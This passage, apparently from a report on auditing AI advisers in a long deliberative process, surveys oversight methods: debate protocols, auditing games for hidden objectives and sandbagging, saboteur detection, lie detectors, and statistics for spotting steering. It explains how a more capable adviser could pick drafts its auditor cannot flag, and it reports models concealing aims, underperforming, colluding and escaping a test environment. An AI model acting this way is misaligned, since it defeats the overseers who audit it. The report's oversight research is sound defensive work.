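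The estimator can limit the prover's gain without finding the flaw. If one of 100 smaller claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks, the estimate is very likely to be off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. Their 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

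This protection also causes some true arguments to lose. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two thirds of them do, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. Moral arguments are often chains in which every premise has to hold. If an estimator gives each of 20 independent premises a 95 per cent chance, the conclusion has only a 36 per cent chance. The rules also depend on a human judging the simplest claims correctly, and it isn't clear who could do that for a claim such as "a digital copy of me would still be me".

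### Auditors at parity, slightly behind and far behind

A limited AI that matches the adviser's ability can make the predictions the selection example requires, namely how far each message will move a participant. If it also has the drafts, it can identify a steering adviser within a few messages. If it has only the sent messages, it needs an outside estimate of how strong the honest case is. Matching the adviser's ability doesn't provide that estimate, and this is the part of Dai's worry that Christiano's reply doesn't answer.

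An auditor slightly behind the adviser will make errors in predicting the effects of messages. Random errors only slow detection. If they have a standard deviation of *s*, the auditor needs about 16 messages instead of seven. The problem is worse if the adviser can tell which effects the auditor will miss. Suppose the auditor can predict 90 per cent of the variance in how far arguments move people, and the adviser can predict all of it. The adviser could then select its drafts using only the remaining 10 per cent. This would still push the participant by about 0.33*s* per message (1.03*s* times the square root of 0.1). The messages would look exactly like honest ones to the auditor, even if it pooled conversations or ranked the drafts.

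A critic as able as the adviser could point out the effects that such an auditor misses. This is probably the best use of debate in an audit, since an auditor slightly less able than the adviser may still be able to check a specific claim about a specific message. But the critic needs a different origin from the adviser, because if both are copies of a model that prefers X, the critic may have no incentive to expose the selection.

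An auditor far less capable than the adviser has little chance of judging the advice for itself. If it can predict only 10 per cent of the variance, the adviser can exert 95 per cent of its full push without the auditor noticing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how such gaps in ability affect oversight by having language models play games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games in eleven.

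They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger through a chain of intermediate models, each checking the next. The chance was 51.7 per cent in a debate game, in which the overseer was the judge, and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game in which five players try to identify one who is secretly working against them. Mafia is closer to the auditor's situation, since a steering adviser also hides which side it is on. Both chances fell when the overseen models were stronger.

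The debate game gave some grounds for optimism. On the main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so an auditor could catch up as it improves. But the models are now old, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other. They warn that advanced AIs might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Some checks work however much more capable the adviser is than the auditor. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes how a person with limited time can test a claim by an AI with unlimited computing power. The person makes a series of small checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim whatever the AI says, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. An auditor could use this method to test an adviser's claim that all its statistics match their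 sources. If 2 per cent of them don't match, 150 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. If the auditor wrongly fails one correct statistic in a hundred, an adviser whose statistics are all correct would pass all 150 checks only about 22 per cent of the time. The method also works only for claims that are definitely true or false and that somebody knows how to check. An auditor could use it to establish that every statement in the fact list is accurate, but not that the list is a fair summary of the case for and against X.

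## Testing the adviser models for hidden aims

An adviser whose every draft leans towards X will pass any test that compares its messages with its drafts, but the auditor can examine the underlying model instead. If all 1,000 advisers are copies of one model, there is only one to examine. The auditor can hold as many test conversations with it as needed, posing as a devout participant in one and a utilitarian in another, without misleading any real participant. With enough access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal calculations.

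Researchers can measure how well this works by hiding an aim in a model themselves and asking other people to find it.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, called an *auditing game*, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model aimed to score well with the system that rated its answers, even when that meant giving worse answers, and had learned to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts it with a team that could also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data.

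Auditors did much worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were given five models. Two performed below their real ability on certain tests. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had caught one of the underperformers, missed the other and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

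Training was still their best method, because a model that hides its ability at a task improves sharply after training on a single correct answer. An auditor can't use this method on an adviser that leans towards X, because nobody can supply the correct answer about X.

Anthropic's auditors caught saboteur models that had no training in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher given two hours to study its reports identified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually. The agent lost this evidence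 when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

AuditBench covers a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 behaviours that it rarely discloses. Some of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, but others resemble a hidden preference for X. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited the models and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

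Using ordinary chat alone, the agent included the right answer among its guesses 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. For the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

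An auditor of the panels would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The agent in AuditBench knew that every model was hiding something, so it could not wrongly flag a model that was hiding nothing.

Planted aims may also differ from those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves concentrated traces in a model. But Taylor and colleagues think planting may make them harder to find, since a model trained directly to underperform need not write down any reasoning about it. If Taylor and colleagues are right, auditors may find it harder to detect an aim that an interested party trained into an adviser than one that a developer introduced by mistake.

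### What access adds

In AuditBench, an auditor that could see inside a model did better than one that could only talk to it, but only on some models. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

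Goyal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from access to a model's internal layers when they trained small detectors to distinguish lies from honest replies by four language models. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors without this access scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 transcripts. Detectors with access to one layer scored 0.92 after 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Further layers improved the scores very little.

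When Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, even those with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67. An auditor cannot know in advance what kind of lie an adviser will tell, and the adviser in the running example does not have to lie at all.

Access to internals can also help an auditor check whether a developer is passing off false answers as the model's own. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with small classifiers that sort inputs into two groups. Detectors given only the reported answers did no better than guessing, while detectors also given every internal layer averaged about 0.69. Without such a check, a developer that wants X to win could give the auditor answers that the real adviser would never have produced.

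### Searching without a suspect

Auditing is easier when the auditor already suspects a particular kind of influence, and *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much easier. The paper calls covert agendas in a model's output *hidden intentions* and describes ten kinds: strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution that closes off a topic, invented consensus, unsafe coding advice, covert advertising, political slant, telling people what they already believe, emotional manipulation, and false or biased information.

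They then asked language models to judge exchanges, half of which contained one of the ten kinds of manipulation. They told some judges which kind to look for, gave others descriptions of all ten, and told the rest only to look for manipulation. The table gives the share of clean exchanges that each judge wrongly flagged, followed by the share of manipulative ones that it missed.

| Judge | Knew the kind | Had all ten descriptions | Had neither |
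|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10%, 12% | 29%, 9% | 19%, 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11%, 18% | 21%, 18% | 10%, 27% |
| o3 | 10%, 22% | 13%, 33% | 3%, 52% |

More capable judges were not reliably better. With only the general instruction, GPT-5.4 missed more manipulation than the much older GPT-4.1, though it raised fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2 per cent under the same instruction but flagged 66 per cent of the clean exchanges. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a kind of manipulation other than the one the researchers had labelled, but that would not explain the misses.

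The test was also easier than an audit of the panels would be, because the hidden intention in each manipulative exchange was expressed openly in a single reply. An adviser in the panels could spread its influence over months.

### A hundred conversations in a million

Manipulation may also be much rarer in the panels than in this test. Suppose the advisers hold a million conversations about X, of which 100 are manipulative, and the auditor has a better detector than any in the table. It catches 95 per cent of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag 95 manipulative conversations and 9,999 clean ones, so only 0.94 per cent of its flags would be correct.

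This percentage is the detector's *precision*. If *h* is the share of manipulative conversations that it catches, *f* the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags, and π the share of all conversations that are manipulative, then

precision = *h*π / (*h*π + *f*(1 − π))

For half the flags to be correct, the detector must raise only 95 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate *f* must be 95/999,900, or about one in 10,500. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is this low, the auditor would have to run the detector on more than 31,000 clean conversations without one false alarm. The auditor would also need to know that those conversations were clean, and Srivastav and colleagues consider it an open question what manipulation-free behaviour looks like in practice.

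Even with a precision below 1 per cent, the auditor could read everything the detector flagged. At 15 minutes each, 10,094 conversations would take about 2,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. That is little work given the importance of an irreversible decision about humanity's future. The loss of privacy is a bigger concern, since almost all of these conversations would be innocent. Readers also make mistakes, so the next table shows the results if each further check is as accurate as the detector and makes its errors independently.

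| Checks passed | Manipulative conversations left | Clean conversations left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

The improvement depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 clean conversations remain flagged and precision is below 2 per cent. Follow-up checks should therefore use different evidence from the first. For instance, the auditor could rerun a flagged conversation on a saved copy of the model with the participant's opinion of X reversed. An honest adviser should challenge weak arguments on either side about equally hard.

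The auditor could also check which panels the flags come from. With a million conversations in 1,000 panels, a panel with no manipulation should produce about ten false alarms, give or take three. If all 100 manipulative conversations took place in one panel, it would have about 104 flags and stand out. If they were spread over 50 panels, each would have only about 12, which could easily be due to chance. But suppose the auditor had a tip-off about those 50 panels, perhaps because they all used documents from one supplier. Together they would have about 594 flags instead of the expected 500, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

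A hundred manipulative conversations would rarely decide the outcome, because even if each moved a different participant's score by 0.2, the average across all 100,000 people would change by only 0.0002. They could do more damage if those participants drafted the proposals or wrote the briefings. If every copy of the adviser shares an aim that slightly affects all million conversations, there may be few clean ones to flag by mistake, but any one conversation may look too innocent to flag.

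### Whether manipulative behaviour changes minds

Detectors like these look for manipulative behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether more of this behaviour means more influence, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either discussed it with the model or read a set of cards that favoured one side.

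The model always had a covert goal of moving people towards one option. For some participants it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, and for others it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Another AI checked its replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of these replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent otherwise.

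In the policy conversations, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. The results on the other topics gave some support to the assumption. Instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen their existing view about investments and more likely to switch sides about supplements. The instructions did not significantly increase the share of people who put money behind their choice on any topic.

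Individual tactics were not a reliable guide either. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned other people or made participants doubt their environment. These are correlations, and the model might, for example, have appealed to fear mainly when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

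A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor estimate of how much an adviser has influenced people. It could still be useful if the auditor's standard forbids false promises even when they don't work. But an auditor who relied on the count would miss a lot of influence, because the model was still persuasive when it used few of the tactics, and the fact list and the rebuttal contain none of them.

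Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The experiment also measured people's views immediately after the conversation, as did *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people. In the panels, a change in views matters if it lasts until the vote.

### Auditors that resemble the adviser

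Much of this testing uses AI auditors, often from the same developer as the model under investigation. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess the alignment of new ones, and in their study a version of Claude graded the saboteurs' replies. This is practical, and the auditor can be about as capable as the adviser. But if both picked up the same bias in training, the auditor may mistake the adviser's slant for a fair account of the debate.

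An auditor from another company might share the bias too, but the organisers can at least measure how much two auditors' misses overlap by giving both the same 100 planted cases of steering. Suppose each misses 20. If their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 16 in common, the second auditor adds little, even if a different company made it.

Organisers also cannot assume that the auditor and adviser will act separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another without permission.

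Human auditors from outside the company would have different blind spots, but they often get less access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

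The organisers of a long reflection could avoid such restrictions by setting the terms of the auditor's access before they choose a developer. They would then reject any developer that refused the terms, which would be much easier than replacing one whose model was already advising 100,000 people.

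## Looking for steering in population data

An auditor who cannot find an aim inside the adviser model can still look for its effects on participants. Suppose an honest adviser opens its answers with a point in favour of X half the time, and a steering adviser does so 52 per cent of the time. A participant who asks 20 questions would get about ten such openings from either adviser. Over 10,000 answers, the honest adviser would produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The steering adviser would produce about 5,200, which is four standard deviations above the honest adviser's average.

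Real AI edits can also show this pattern. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models polish people's posts and analysed only the edits that left a post on its original side of the debate. Someone checking one of these edits could reasonably have approved it, but the tilt appeared when the researchers averaged hundreds of them.

More data reduces only random error, though. The auditor still wouldn't know how strong the honest case for X is, and if that case is strong, opening with a favourable point 60 per cent of the time might be fair.

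### Four signatures and their innocent causes

Steering might show up as shared wording. If people in hundreds of separate panels start calling death "an engineering fault", their advisers may have supplied the phrase. But people also share wording deliberately. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million public comments to 44 US government agencies about proposed regulations. Campaign groups often give supporters a template for these comments, and thousands of people submit it with few changes or none.

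The researchers grouped near-identical comments using MinHash, an algorithm that turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts sharing many word sequences get lists that mostly match. They then analysed one representative comment from each group. This stops a mass campaign from dominating the data, but it doesn't show whether the people who sent the template believed it, though many of them probably did.

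*Synchronised timing* is another possible sign. Suppose the average score in a panel jumps sharply about once every 200 days. On a typical day about five of the 1,000 panels would jump, so 40 jumping on the same day would be far too many to be a coincidence. But news or a deadline could easily explain it. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) found more AI-written text in peer reviews for AI conferences when the reviews were submitted within three days of the deadline, perhaps because the reviewers were in a hurry.

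Organisers can make timing more informative by updating the advisers in different panels on randomly chosen dates. If the jumps in each panel follow that panel's update, the advisers are probably responsible, because news would reach every panel at about the same time.

An auditor might also find that *people's opinions shift more the more they use one adviser*. Steering would produce this pattern, but so would good teaching. It would also appear if people who were already warming to X talked more to an adviser that argued for it because they enjoyed it.

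Statistical adjustments may not remove such alternative explanations. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compared the scores that reviewers gave to papers at a leading AI conference. Reviews written with AI help gave higher scores than unaided ones, by 0.25 points for papers with no detectable AI help and by 0.63 points for papers written with AI help. AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, even after the researchers adjusted for each paper's subject area.

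Also controlling for the quality of the papers eliminated the apparent favouritism. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. An auditor who adjusts for participants' age, education and religion could similarly miss the one characteristic that explains the pattern.

Finally, steering could cause a *break in a long opinion series*. The auditor fits a line to scores from before the suspected steering, extends it, and measures how far later scores depart from it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied this method to word use. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33 per cent of biomedical abstracts would have contained the word "these" in December 2025. The actual figure was 50 per cent.

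AI writing tools are a plausible explanation for that gap, because little else changed scientists' vocabulary so suddenly. A break in opinions about X would have many more possible causes, such as a discovery about consciousness, a disaster, or a small change in the survey's wording. Holzwarth and colleagues also warn that a trend line becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the data. Scores from the first five years of a long reflection would be a poor basis for predicting those in its fiftieth.

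### Estimating how many texts AI wrote

An auditor can also use shared wording to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote. Suppose each of the 100,000 participants submits a statement about X, which the organisers asked them to write themselves. A certain phrase occurs in 2 per cent of human texts and 12 per cent of AI texts, and the auditor finds it in 3 per cent of the statements.

If β is the share that AI wrote, then

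0.03 = (1 − β) × 0.02 + β × 0.12

and so

β = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.12 − 0.02) = 0.10

About 10 per cent of the statements are therefore AI-written. The observed 3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.054 percentage points. Dividing by 0.10 raises that error to 0.54 points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about one point either side of the estimate.

The same phrase is much weaker evidence about any single statement. It appears in about 1,200 of the 10,000 AI-written statements and about 1,800 of the 90,000 human ones, so a statement containing it has only a 40 per cent chance of being AI-written. Organisers who rejected every statement with the phrase would throw out about 1,800 human statements and keep about 8,800 AI-written ones.

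The margin of one point also holds only if the auditor knows the rates of 2 and 12 per cent exactly. If people have picked up the phrase from AI, and the human rate is really 2.5 per cent, the estimate drops to about 5 per cent. If participants used a model that produces the phrase only 7 per cent of the time, the estimate doubles to 20 per cent. Collecting more statements would not correct either mistake.

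Liang and colleagues developed an estimate of this kind for peer reviews. They used every non-technical adjective instead of a single phrase. Some adjectives had become far more common in reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), including "meticulous", which was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. The method has four steps:

1. Give a language model the instructions that human reviewers received, and have it review papers.
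2. Measure how often each adjective occurs in these reviews and in human reviews from before ChatGPT.
3. Mix the two kinds of review in known proportions, and check that the method recovers them.
4. Find the proportion that makes the adjectives in the new reviews most probable.

In tests on mixtures, the method was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. The best of the detectors it was compared with, which classify texts one at a time, was off by up to 11.2 points. Errors in classifying individual texts can add up in one direction, whereas the method estimates the mixture without classifying each review.

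Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found no significant increase at the Nature family of journals. Their method also attributed to AI about 2 per cent of the conference reviews from before ChatGPT, which must be nearly all error. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of research papers, corrects its later estimates for this kind of error using the rate found in texts from before AI writing tools.

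AI writing has become much more common since then. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to individual reviews and found that 26.65 per cent of those at the latest ICLR they studied were more than 15 per cent AI text. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a commercial detector classed over 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited such reviews. Researchers have also extended these methods beyond science, for example to government documents in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

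Holzwarth and colleagues give the highest figure, estimating that 89 per cent of biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing. They count a paper if AI helped with any part of it, whereas the 2024 estimates give the AI-assisted share of all review text.

Holzwarth and colleagues also avoid having to know how often AI uses a word. They assume the highest rate possible, 100 per cent, which gives the smallest share of AI texts that could explain the data:

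β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *q* is the share of texts that contain the word and *p* the share expected without AI. For "these", this gives 0.17/0.67, so AI helped with at least 25 per cent of the abstracts. For the phrase in the participants' statements it gives only 1 per cent, a true but nearly useless answer. The researchers get a higher minimum by counting papers that contain any of a large set of words that AI favours, since almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one.

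The advantage is considerable, because the rate in AI texts depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that estimated AI use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. Each used its own AI-generated texts for comparison, and their estimates were 35 and 18 per cent. The newer method still depends on the human rate, which changes as people imitate AI or avoid words associated with it.

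Estimates of how much text AI wrote don't measure how much AI steered people's views. Liang and colleagues found that light proofreading by AI barely raised their estimate, but using AI to expand a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs raised it about as much as using AI to write the review from scratch. A high estimate may therefore reflect participants who formed their own views of X and asked an AI to put them into sentences.

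The AI may still have changed what she argued. Spangher and colleagues used models to write comments on proposed US regulations and compared them with real comments. The models' comments agreed with up to 68 per cent of the claims from government commenters and as few as 26 per cent of those from labour unions. If 10 per cent of the statements about X are AI-written, the auditor should check whether phrases typical of AI appear more often on one side.

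### Panels without advisers

Organisers can learn much more about causes by running an experiment during the deliberation. They choose 50 of the 1,000 panels by lottery to deliberate without AI advisers, then compare the average scores of the two groups. The lottery matters because panels that volunteered to do without AI would probably have started with different views.

Suppose panel averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, where a point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

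8 × √(1/50 + 1/950) ≈ 1.16 points

For a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift (its *power*), the shift must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here means a shift of about 3 points.

The number of panels matters more than the number of people. Members of a panel influence one another, so 5,000 people in 50 panels provide much less evidence than 5,000 who deliberate alone. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points and panel members did not affect each other, panel averages would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, not 8.

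The secretly biased advisers in the running example raise scores by 2 points. With 50 adviser-free panels, the experiment would detect this effect only about 40 per cent of the time. To detect it more often, the organisers could set aside more panels, or measure opinions before the deliberation and adjust for each panel's starting average. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a panel's starting and final averages.

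| Panels without advisers | Detectable shift, final scores only | Detectable shift, allowing for starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 150 | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

Measuring starting opinions is clearly the cheaper improvement because it reduces the number of panels needed from 150 to 50. It also means fewer participants have to go without whatever good the advisers do.

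Comparing averages would usually miss an interested party that reached only 50 of 1,000 panels, because raising those by 20 points lifts the overall average by one. The auditor could instead look at the most extreme panels. If honest panels' averages follow a bell curve, about 23 of 1,000 should finish more than 16 points above the expected average. The interference would raise that number to about 56. But the auditor would need reason to believe that honest panels follow a bell curve, since a few with very persuasive members could also produce more high averages than the curve predicts.

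The adviser-free panels may still be influenced by AI. Their members can talk to chatbots at home, and *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites research suggesting that expressions typical of language models are entering human speech. If the same influence reaches panels with and without advisers, the difference between them shrinks, and the auditor underestimates the advisers' effect.

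Even a perfect experiment shows only that the advisers influenced opinion, not that they did so illegitimately. Suppose the panels with advisers finish five points higher. The same difference could result from the advisers correcting a common mistake about how much energy digital people would need, or from their sending the misleading fact list described earlier.

Grisold and Schneider's results suggest another innocent reason for a large difference. They simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the people, some of whom could also consult an AI. An AI told to be neutral had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, arguably because similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views. The simulation can only suggest hypotheses about real people, but if the same pattern holds for them, a neutral adviser may have the greatest effect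 on the panels that most needed an outside view.

### Fake comments to regulators

People can fabricate a population's opinions in a public consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging them for faster access to consumers. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the repeal were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

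About 8.5 million comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded. The campaign hired firms to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses, according to passages of the report that Common Dreams (2021) quotes. The comments carried the names and details of real people who had not consented (Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*). Another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

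BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that the Attorney General's findings echoed those of a 2019 investigation of the comments by journalists. On his blog, Schneier on Security (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the attack was discovered because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments on the same scale. An unusual pattern in the text can help investigators decide where to look, but to establish fraud they also have to find out whether the people named agreed to the comments.

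A more recent case shows how hard that can be. In June 2025 the air quality agency for much of Southern California considered charges that would have discouraged new gas heaters. The agency usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) cites public records showing that they came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. The consultant behind the campaign had also taken credit for it in a sponsored article.

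Takemura recounts in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff at the agency noticed oddities in the messages. Several came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied: two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about theirs.

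Those five replies are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. People who had never written to the agency may also have been more likely to answer, which would bias the sample. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten. He also denies that AI wrote the letters, so it isn't clear that AI had any part in the text.

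It is equally unclear whether the emails changed the result. The board rejected the plan seven to five. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many opposed the plan because of its cost. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the Los Angeles Times story, reports that a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances.

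Organisers of a long reflection could check for forgery much more easily, because they would know who the participants were and could require them to answer. If 3 per cent of the statements about X were forged, asking 172 randomly chosen participants whether they wrote the statements attributed to them would uncover at least one forgery more than 99 per cent of the time. But this would not reveal whether an adviser had steered a participant towards a view she sincerely stated.

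### Fast arguments and patient campaigns

A good new argument can produce the same patterns in population data as steering. Suppose one participant thinks of such an argument for X and puts it in a memorable phrase. Her friends repeat it, and within a month advisers are passing it on in 400 panels. The same wording appears across the panels, and scores rise at about the same time, producing a sharp upward break in the opinion series. The people who spend longest discussing the argument with their advisers change their views most. Panels without advisers hear the argument later, so even the randomised comparison shows a difference.

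A rapid change in participants' views would look the same in the data whether or not an interested party had planted the argument behind it. The auditor could try to trace the argument's origin, but participants might be right to accept it even if somebody had planted it. Treating every rapid change as suspect would penalise the kind of moral discovery that a long reflection is meant to produce.

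A slow campaign can be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in opinion. Suppose it raises the average score by 0.002 a year, using varied wording and irregular timing. Opinion also moves up or down by about 0.01 a year for other reasons, and those changes persist. The auditor would then need about 100 years of data before the average annual change was two standard errors from zero, and by then the campaign would have raised the score by 0.2. If the campaign had begun before the first survey, the series would contain no break.

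If the campaign worked only through the advisers, the 50 panels without them would probably reveal it much sooner. The gap between panels with and without advisers would reach 3 points after about 16 years, provided the panels without advisers stayed free of AI influence. But if the campaign worked through schools, novels and family conversations, both groups would drift by the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal the campaign.

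## Finding distortion that nobody intended

Even without a campaign, all 1,000 panels may drift in the same direction because of how messages pass between participants, the order in which people vote, or whom they happen to hear from. This is structural distortion, and it can occur even if every participant and adviser acts honestly.

### An editor that changes what people say

Suppose participants send each other statements about a topic, and the advisers polish each statement first. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this kind of editing with nine language models on 13 contested topics. Five classifiers together scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

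The models often changed the opinion even when instructed to preserve it. One person joked under a feminist hashtag that trying to improve the world apparently made them ugly. A version of Meta's Llama turned the joke into a proud declaration, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.97. Another person mocked a warning about cracking ice and called climate change a hoax. A Mistral model missed the sarcasm and wrote an earnest post about the Arctic, raising the score from 0.21 to 0.97.

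Complete reversals like the second one were common on some topics. By the classifiers' scores, Google's Gemma 3 12B turned 61 per cent of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, but reversed fewer than 1 per cent of those in favour. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the figures were 19 per cent and 1 per cent. Some of these reversals may be classifier errors. The classifiers misjudged about 18 per cent of the human-written posts on feminism, and they might mistake a cheerful tone for support.

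A participant would probably reject an edit that reversed her opinion, but she is more likely to accept one that makes her sound slightly keener on X than she is. Small distortions like this can grow as people respond to one another.

### How a small tilt grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this growth with a mathematical model. Each person has a starting view and never entirely gives it up. In every round, her new view is a weighted average of her starting view, with weight *k*, and what she hears from others, with weight 1 − *k*. So *k* measures how stubborn she is. The AI edits every message and pulls it towards the AI's own neutral point, ν. A message that expresses opinion *x* arrives as

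*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

where *m* is the share of the original opinion that the AI keeps. Without the AI, this is a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which researchers have tested in experiments with people.

Let *x*₀ be the average starting view and *x* the average once opinions settle. In the simplest case,

*x* = *kx*₀ + (1 − *k*)[*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν]

and solving for *x* gives

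*x* − *x*₀ = [(1 − *k*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*))] × (1 − *m*)(ν − *x*₀)

The last part, (1 − *m*)(ν − *x*₀), is the one-off tilt, which is the average change if the AI edited everyone's starting view once. The fraction in square brackets is the amplification.

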